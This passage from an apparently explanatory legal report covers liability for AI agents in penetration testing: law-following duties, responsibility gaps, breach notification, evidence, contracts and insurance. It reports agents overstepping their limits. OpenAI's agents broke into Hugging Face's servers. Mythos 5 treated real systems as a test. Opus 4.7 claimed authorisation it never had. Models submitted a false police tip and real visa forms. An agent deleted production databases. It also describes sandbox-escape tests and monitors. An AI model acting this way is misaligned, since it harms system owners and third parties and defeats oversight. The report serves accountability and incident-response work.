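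One proposal would require the people responsible for future AI agents to design them to obey a broad set of laws and to refuse illegal orders. It concerns agents as capable as a human expert at anything done on a computer. The requirement would matter most in government, where the threat of damages is weak because officials are often immune from lawsuits.

The proposal could help with the problem of the missing employee. If a court could find that OpenAI's agents had broken a duty by entering Hugging Face's servers, a legislature could make OpenAI liable for that breach. O'Keefe and colleagues insist that an agent's duties would not excuse the people behind it.

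Examples of bearing duties without rights are rare, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the main historical one is slavery. In 1859 Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman called Amy was a "person" whom a court could punish for stealing mail, although the law also treated her as property. The law wronged Amy because she was a human being with a life of her own to protect. O'Keefe and colleagues mention slavery for completeness and reject it as a model, but they leave open whether an AI could ever have interests that deserve protection.

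*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies a less troubling precedent in Spain's "entities without legal personality". Under Spanish tax law, for instance, an estate that the heirs have not yet accepted can owe tax. People administer the estate and pay the tax, as they would have to for an AI agent.

Many legal duties depend on a state of mind. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an intention may consist largely of a plan or a tendency to bring something about, and that a machine can have either. If that is too controversial, courts could infer a machine's state of mind from outward signs, as they already do with people. The experiments on Mythos 5 show how hard that inference would be in practice, because what the model wrote about reality had little connection with what it did.

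Hernandez Delgado is more doubtful about the engineering. Research on how models behave gives little reason to think that a developer can build lasting obedience to the law into a model. For example, a reminder to Mythos 5 of its limits lost much of its effect within three turns.

The incidents also suggest that an agent trying to obey the law may still break it because it is wrong about whose computer it has reached. Opus 4.7, for example, usually claimed an authorisation that nobody had given it. A rule against unauthorised access is of limited use if the agent does not check who authorised the access. An instruction to stop unless the address is on a list requires much less understanding.

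O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe such agents as "plausibly desirable" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, and the evidence supports about as much. For now, a duty on an agent works mainly as a design requirement for the agent's developer. The agent has nothing to lose if it breaks the duty, so any penalty must fall on somebody else.

### Operational agency: the agent as evidence

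Mukherjee and Chang want the law to stay focused on people. They begin with a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, and both the user and the developer can argue that the agents acted independently.

They call legal personhood for the agent an "opaque" fiction because the court's inquiry would stop at the agent. They propose a "permeable" fiction instead, called operational agency. The court would examine the agent as if it had purposes and foresight, but only to learn about the people who built and used it.

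The court would look for evidence of human fault in the agent's goals, as shown by what its training rewarded, and in its foresight and safeguards. It would then diagram who and what had influenced the outcome, and divide the blame among the people in the diagram.

In 2023, a self-driving car made by Cruise struck a pedestrian and stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath. Mukherjee and Chang explain that the car's sensors had detected and tracked her, but its software misread the collision and started a standard safety manoeuvre. There was no driver whose intentions a court could examine, but the court could still ask why Cruise had built a car that would pull over without checking what was underneath it.

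The evidence about foresight is the most useful for the break-ins of 2026. Separate copies of Mythos 5 classified most of the results from its attack as probably coming from real systems, so Anthropic could have run a second copy during the test and used it to check whether the machines looked real. A victim could argue that Anthropic missed a cheap precaution, though Anthropic could answer that nobody had thought of it at the time.

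An agent's goals are much weaker evidence of human intent. Mukherjee and Chang describe these goals as the encoded will of the agent's human creators, which is fair if a developer rewards an agent for copying protected works. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after being told to attack practice software, and nobody has found a human who wanted them to do so. Training can produce tendencies that the developer never chose. If a court treated every such tendency as someone's intention, it would convict people for things they did not intend.

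### When nobody could have known

A court can make someone pay without deciding that anyone deserves blame. Andreas Matthias's responsibility gap is a common reason for doubting that anyone does. We normally hold manufacturers responsible for their machines because they control what the machines do, but they lack that control when a machine learns to behave unpredictably. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

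Krook compares this with an older problem from business ethics known as "many hands". In a large company, so many people may contribute to a bad outcome that no one person seems responsible for it. A gap in Matthias's sense, by contrast, can arise with only one maker and one user.

Under Luciano Floridi's theory of distributed moral responsibility, everyone who helped cause the harm is responsible unless they have an excuse, which avoids a gap in responsibility. He borrowed part of the idea from strict liability. He aims to give everyone involved a reason to watch how their contributions combine.

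Madeleine Clare Elish was concerned that the wrong person gets blamed when automated systems fail. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control of an aircraft that the autopilot usually flew. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Elish thought they should have included more about how automation had left the pilots out of practice and confused.

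Happe and colleagues' toolmaker, whose safeguards fail after a stronger model replaces the original one, is a good test of these ideas. Either the user or the model's provider may have made the change, and by assumption nobody could have foreseen its effect when the toolmaker released the tool.

Suppose the security firm from the clinic example is using this tool, and the agent enters the pharmacy's computer. Matthias would find a responsibility gap, at least for the toolmaker, who could neither foresee nor prevent the break-in. But the gap is smaller if somebody chose to change the model. A lead tester who switched to a new model could have tried it on a practice network before using it on the clinic's systems. If the provider upgraded the model without telling anyone, she had no chance to test it, and the provider bears more responsibility.

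Under Floridi's theory, the toolmaker, the tester and the provider would all start out fully responsible. Happe and colleagues object that the toolmaker could not have known. They are right about blame, but their objection has less force if responsibility means having to help put things right. Once the toolmaker hears about the pharmacy, it should warn its other customers and repair the safeguard, even if it did nothing wrong before.

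Elish's warning applies to the junior tester. Suppose the firm has him approve each of the agent's commands, several hundred an hour, and one command opens a connection to the pharmacy. His click would be the last human act before the break-in, so he would be easy to blame. But no one could have checked those commands properly, and his managers set the pace. He would be much less to blame than if he had recognised the pharmacy's name and let the agent carry on.

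It is also becoming harder to accept that nobody could have foreseen the failure, because anyone who builds such a tool now knows that users will plug in stronger models. Happe and colleagues recommend that toolmakers name the exact model versions they have tested, try at least two models, and keep logs that allow an investigation afterwards. A toolmaker could also make the agent refuse to start with an untested model. A toolmaker that did none of this would struggle to argue that the failure was unforeseeable.

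### Which of a tester's duties need a person?

Some professional standards for human testers can be restated as requirements on an agent's behaviour. An operator can check whether the agent meets these requirements without deciding whether it understands anything.

| A tester's duty | As a requirement on the agent | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the scope | Send nothing to an address that is not on the list | Draw up the list and get the owner's consent |
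| Do no more than necessary to prove a flaw | Count the records instead of copying them | Decide whether the proof is worth the risk |
| Be competent | Pass a trial on a practice network after every change of model | Decide what counts as passing |
| Refuse illegal work | Decline the task and raise an alert | Act on the alert |
| Submit to professional discipline | None | Risk losing a certificate |
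| Compensate for harm | None | Pay |

Consent needs a person because an agent has no authority to give or accept it. An agent might one day, however, be as good as an experienced tester at judging whether a test is worth its risks. But if the agent wrongly decides that a small danger to the pharmacy is acceptable, the pharmacy is still entitled to ask who let it make that decision.

A refusal can also achieve little by itself. The few agents that declined to attack Hugging Face did what a rule would have required, but hundreds of others carried on, and nobody at OpenAI intervened in time. At a security firm, the employer knows that a tester who refuses an illegal job can complain to her manager, resign or call the police.

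Discipline and compensation both require a party with something to lose. Withdrawing a model may protect the next third party, but it doesn't restore the pharmacy's missing record, and only a person or a company can pay for that loss.

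## After the event: notice, evidence, contracts and insurance

The pharmacy in the clinic example cannot make a claim until it learns that an agent has accessed its computer. It then has to find out whose agent it was, prove what the agent did, and find a defendant or an insurer that can pay.

### How long it took to tell the owners

| Case | First known act | When the operator told the owner or the authorities | Time between |
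|---|---|---|---|
| UK test | 25 July | 28 July (authorities) | 3 days |
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 7 October | 81 days |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | April | From 27 July | About three months for the earliest |
| Early Opus 4.6 | January | August or early September | At least six months |

Anthropic stopped all its security evaluations on the day it began searching its records, and it wrote to the three companies four days later. The search began about three months after the first of those break-ins. That delay matters more to a system's owner than the four days, because a stolen password works until somebody changes it.

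The Philadelphia case began when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in its form as if it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. The 81-day delay would have been much more serious if detectives had spent that time pursuing the false lead.

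A similar mistake happened 20 times on a State Department website. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a model was meant to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

AISI was the fastest to respond. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour of discovering what the agents were doing. It briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Pinsent Masons. The agents had already been active for three days. In a technical paper quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions and described the attempts as unsuccessful.

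Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, so Lowenstein Sandler is wrong to say that none of OpenAI's or Anthropic's victims identified the activity themselves. The attack still ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

Operators now promise to notice problems sooner. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves it. Anthropic has built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The runs behind Anthropic's four break-ins each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an alert in the first hour could have prevented most of what followed.

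### Who must tell whom

Most notification laws apply to the organisation that lost the data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that learns of a breach of personal data has 72 hours to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, it must tell them too. Every American state has its own law. Since January 2026, California has required companies to tell affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach. American pharmacies also come under federal health privacy rules, which allow at most 60 days to give notice.

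These periods run from discovery, so an owner that has noticed nothing may have no deadline until the operator notifies it. The owner then has urgent and expensive work to do. The pharmacy would have to establish whose prescriptions the agent had read, and would need the operator's records to do so.

Breach laws usually do not require notice if the agent took only source code or server keys, because these are not personal data. It is unclear what a laboratory must do when it finds another company's customer records in its own transcripts. American tort law can require someone who has created a continuing danger to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, but the rule concerns physical harm. A laboratory that holds a stranger's working passwords should warn the stranger at once, even if no statute requires it to. If it waits and a criminal uses the passwords, the delay may support a negligence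 claim.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents might fit that description, but a model that treats its test as a simulation probably does not.

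In October 2026 a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process. NIST and two security agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents. These steps may speed up reports to the government, but a task force cannot create a legal duty towards the pharmacy.

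### What the incident-reporting bill would add

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, about two weeks before the Hugging Face attack. According to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), the bill would require developers to report certain incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. These include a model's attempts to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, and cybersecurity threats to public safety. The department would have to tell Congress about the most serious cases within 48 hours. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $2 million.

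The bill's most useful feature is that it covers warning signs as well as completed attacks. If the activity behind OpenAI's security alert of 27 June had counted as an attempt to bypass safeguards, the company would have had to report it by 4 July, a week before its agents ran code at Hugging Face. Someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents were doing and sign it, even if the department had done nothing with the report.

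The bill's reporting deadline would not have helped Anthropic's victims, because Anthropic discovered nothing until July. The reports would also go to the government, and neither account of the bill mentions a duty to tell the system's owner, which Congress could add in one sentence. A separate Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

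### Tracing an action to an operator

An owner that detects an intruder on its own has only part of the evidence it needs.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Access log of the system entered | The owner | When the visitor came, from which network address and with which password |
| Logs of services used on the way | Cloud and hosting companies | Which customer was using that address |
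| Account and billing records | The developer or the scaffold's maker | Which operator was running an agent at the time |
| Transcript of the run | The operator, sometimes also the developer | The instructions, commands and written reasoning |
| Alerts, approvals and staff messages | The operator | What people knew and when |

An investigator who relies only on the owner's log can blame the wrong person. OpenAI's agents took Hugging Face users' credentials and used a Modal customer's application as a base, so an investigator might have blamed those users or that customer.

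OpenAI and Hugging Face each held half of the proof and established the link by comparing their records. The stolen credentials matched, and Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. The companies compared records only because OpenAI called Hugging Face.

If nobody contacts the owner of the affected system, the owner can ask a court to help identify who was responsible. In the United States, it can sue an unnamed defendant and seek an order requiring the hosting company to identify its customer. English courts can make similar orders under *Norwich Pharmacal* (1973), in which the House of Lords made the customs authorities name the importers of a chemical so that the patent owner could sue them. If an agent has passed through four services, the owner may need four such orders, and hosting companies often delete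 their logs within months. An owner who learns of the event late can therefore lose the evidence long before the time limit for suing expires.

An agent could instead identify itself with a digital signature, which is harder to fake than the user-agent string that Perplexity left uninformative. The agent's provider publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website uses the published key to check who sent it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent has signed its requests this way since 2025. The signature identifies the provider, which then has to look up which customer was using the agent.

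Signatures work for agents that visit websites openly. An agent that breaks in through somebody else's account will not sign anything, so signatures would not have exposed the attack on Hugging Face. A laboratory that deliberately gives a test internet access could at least send all the test's traffic through one address and publish a phone number there. Researchers who scan the internet have done this for years so that system owners who object can ask them to stop.

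### When the defendant keeps the transcripts

The company that may have to pay for what an agent did usually has the only copy of the transcript. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each reviewed their records only after an outside event prompted them to.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) advises companies to keep records of each agent's permissions, prompts, system instructions, tool use, approvals and security alerts as a possible defence. A company that expects to be sued must not destroy these records, even if they would hurt its case. When electronic records are lost, American federal courts reserve the harshest penalties for parties that meant to deprive the other side of them. A company may face no penalty for a log it deleted on its ordinary schedule before anyone had noticed an incident.

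Responding to an attack can also destroy evidence. On 20 July OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used to communicate, and OpenAI wiped and reinstalled compromised machines. Both were sensible ways to stop the agents. OpenAI had kept the storage of the package server it took offline on 5 July, which shows that responders can often make a copy first.

The owner can demand the transcripts once a lawsuit begins, but to sue, it must already know enough to write a plausible complaint. The laboratory may also claim that its outside investigators' findings are confidential because they were working for its lawyers, as CrowdStrike was for OpenAI's. Courts do not always accept this claim. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security company's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without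 the threat of a lawsuit.

The model itself is also evidence. Anthropic was able to test whether Mythos 5 would have heeded a reminder only because it could rerun the model from the middle of the attack. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. That is a reasonable precaution, but an expert for Hugging Face could not run a similar experiment unless OpenAI or a court gave her access to the model.

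A laboratory could make its records more trustworthy without publishing them by computing a short digital fingerprint of its logs each day and depositing it with an outsider. If anyone later changed a line, the fingerprint would no longer match, so nobody could quietly edit the record after a victim complains. This would not reveal an incident or prevent the laboratory from leaving something out of the original log.

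### Indemnities, caps and security requirements

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss, often including the cost of defending a lawsuit. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. Neither affects the pharmacy's right to sue, because the pharmacy signed no contract.

In a penetration testing contract, the client commonly confirms that it has the right to test every listed system and agrees to indemnify the tester if it does not. The clinic's manager listed a machine that belonged to the pharmacy, so the clinic might have to reimburse the security firm for the pharmacy's claim. The contract would need to state the promise clearly, because American courts are reluctant to let a party recover for its own carelessness under vague wording.

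The firm will get much less from the developer. Under its 2025 business terms, Anthropic had to defend customers against claims that their permitted use of Claude infringed someone's intellectual property, but it made no similar promise about break-ins. Customers had to defend Anthropic against claims that arose from their breaking its rules. Each side's ordinary liability was capped at the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, so a firm that had paid $20,000 could recover at most that amount.

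Amazon's automated penetration-testing service comes under similar terms. Amazon's standard cloud agreement has long made customers responsible for outsiders' claims over their use of its services and capped Amazon's liability at a year's fees for the service in question. Amazon also makes customers prove that they control a web domain before its agent attacks it, for example by adding a code to the domain's public records. This check protects outsiders better than any indemnity. The clinic could not have passed it for the pharmacy's website.

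Anthropic now asks for comparable checks from every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Besides the written scope, its requirements include these:

- Tests run by default in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and the partner checks this before every evaluation.
- Before the real runs, the partner has the model try to escape, under close supervision and with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
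- The partner confirms that the task can be solved, since agents tend to look elsewhere when it cannot.
- A monitor that knows the scope watches each run, alerts a person to any violation and ends the exercise.

The escape test addresses the kind of failure OpenAI had, and the connection check addresses Anthropic's. But the published requirements do not cover who tells a stranger about a break-in or who pays for it, and they do not make the partner carry insurance. A small testing company might follow them all and still be unable to pay a large claim. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that a business ask its suppliers to promise to notify it of incidents that start in a vendor's systems and reach its own, even if the business has no contract with that vendor. This works only if the business has a contract with someone in the chain.

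### What insurers cover

Companies buy several kinds of insurance that might apply to a break-in. A cyber policy usually covers the holder's own costs after an attack, such as investigators' fees and lost income, along with some claims by outsiders. Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in work for clients. General liability insurance covers injury and property damage.

The victim has the easier insurance claim, because most cyber policies count it as an intrusion if an outsider's agent enters the pharmacy's computer without permission, whether or not a human directed it. Insurers often require prompt notice, and many policies cover only incidents that the holder discovers while the policy is in force. A company that learned in July about a break-in from April may therefore have to claim on a different policy from the one it had in April.

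The operator's insurance cover is much less certain. Erin Kenneally, a writer on cyber insurance, asked in 2025 whether a network security policy would cover lawsuits over unauthorised access by the policyholder's own agents. *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* (Hinton, 2026) applies her question to Anthropic's incidents. Cyber policies often require a failure of the policyholder's security, and OpenAI could argue that an agent's escape from its sandbox was such a failure. AISI would find that harder to argue, because its agents used a connection that the institute had given them. Professional liability insurance may not cover a laboratory's tests of its own model either, because they are not work for a client.

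General liability insurance is a poor fit even without an exclusion for AI. The standard American form covers damage to tangible property, which it defines to exclude electronic data. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add standard generative AI exclusions from Verisk, which drafts the forms most of them use. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to any use of AI. Some insurers have instead moved to include AI. Coalition, for example, has offered wording since 2024 confirming that a security failure caused by AI counts as a security failure.

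Insurers are unsure which policy should pay. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the insurer AXA XL described four kinds of AI loss that would fall under different policies, but did not say which policy would cover which loss. The analytics company CyberCube drew a grid of six types of AI event and eleven types of policy. It left all 66 squares blank for insurers to mark as covered, unclear or excluded, because the answers depend on each insurer's wording, according to *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026).

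*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) opens with a coding agent that deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS in April. A loss of that kind may involve no intruder, which makes it harder to claim under a policy written for attacks. Anyone who hires a tester that uses agents should ask to see the policy wording, because a certificate that only names "cyber insurance" does not show whether the policy covers losses the agents cause.

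Allen (2026), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers' withdrawal could hold back the use of AI. The paper proposes government measures to build up the AI insurance market. Third parties harmed by an AI agent also have reason to want this market, since an operator without insurance may be unable to pay them.

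### A claim of $500,000

Suppose the clinic's manager put a machine on the target list, forgetting that the clinic had sold it to the pharmacy, and the security firm did not check who owned it. The agent deletes all the pharmacy's prescription records. Restoring them and closing for a week costs $500,000. The figures here are invented and leave out legal fees.

The pharmacy pays first because its bills come due before anyone has admitted fault. Under its cyber policy, it pays the first $25,000 and its insurer pays the other $475,000. The insurer then takes over the pharmacy's right to sue (subrogation) and sues the firm. A court finds the firm negligent but deducts 10% because the pharmacy had left a default password in place, so the firm owes $450,000. Under the pharmacy's policy, this money goes to the insurer.

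The firm pays the first $50,000 under its professional liability policy, and its insurer pays $400,000. The insurer then seeks reimbursement from the clinic, which had agreed to indemnify the firm for up to $300,000 if the clinic listed a machine it had no right to test. The developer pays nothing because the firm had accepted the risk of using the agent.

| Who has borne the loss | After the pharmacy's insurer pays | After the judgment | After the firm's insurer pays | After the clinic pays |
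|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Pharmacy's insurer | $475,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Security firm | $0 | $450,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Firm's insurer | $0 | $0 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Clinic | $0 | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Developer | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The clinic bears most of the loss, which is reasonable because its mistake put the pharmacy on the list. But this outcome depends on each earlier step. If the firm's policy excluded AI, the firm would have to pay the whole $450,000 and then recover $300,000 from the clinic, and a small firm might go bankrupt before it got that money back.

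If the agent had only copied the records, a court might reject the negligence claim because the loss was purely economic. The pharmacy and its insurer would then bear the same costs, as they would if nobody found out whose agent it was. A pharmacy without insurance would bear the full $500,000.

When a laboratory runs its own test, there is no client to indemnify anyone. The laboratory can seek compensation only from its evaluation partner and its insurers. If the contract caps the partner's liability at a year's fees, the laboratory or its insurers will probably bear most of the loss.
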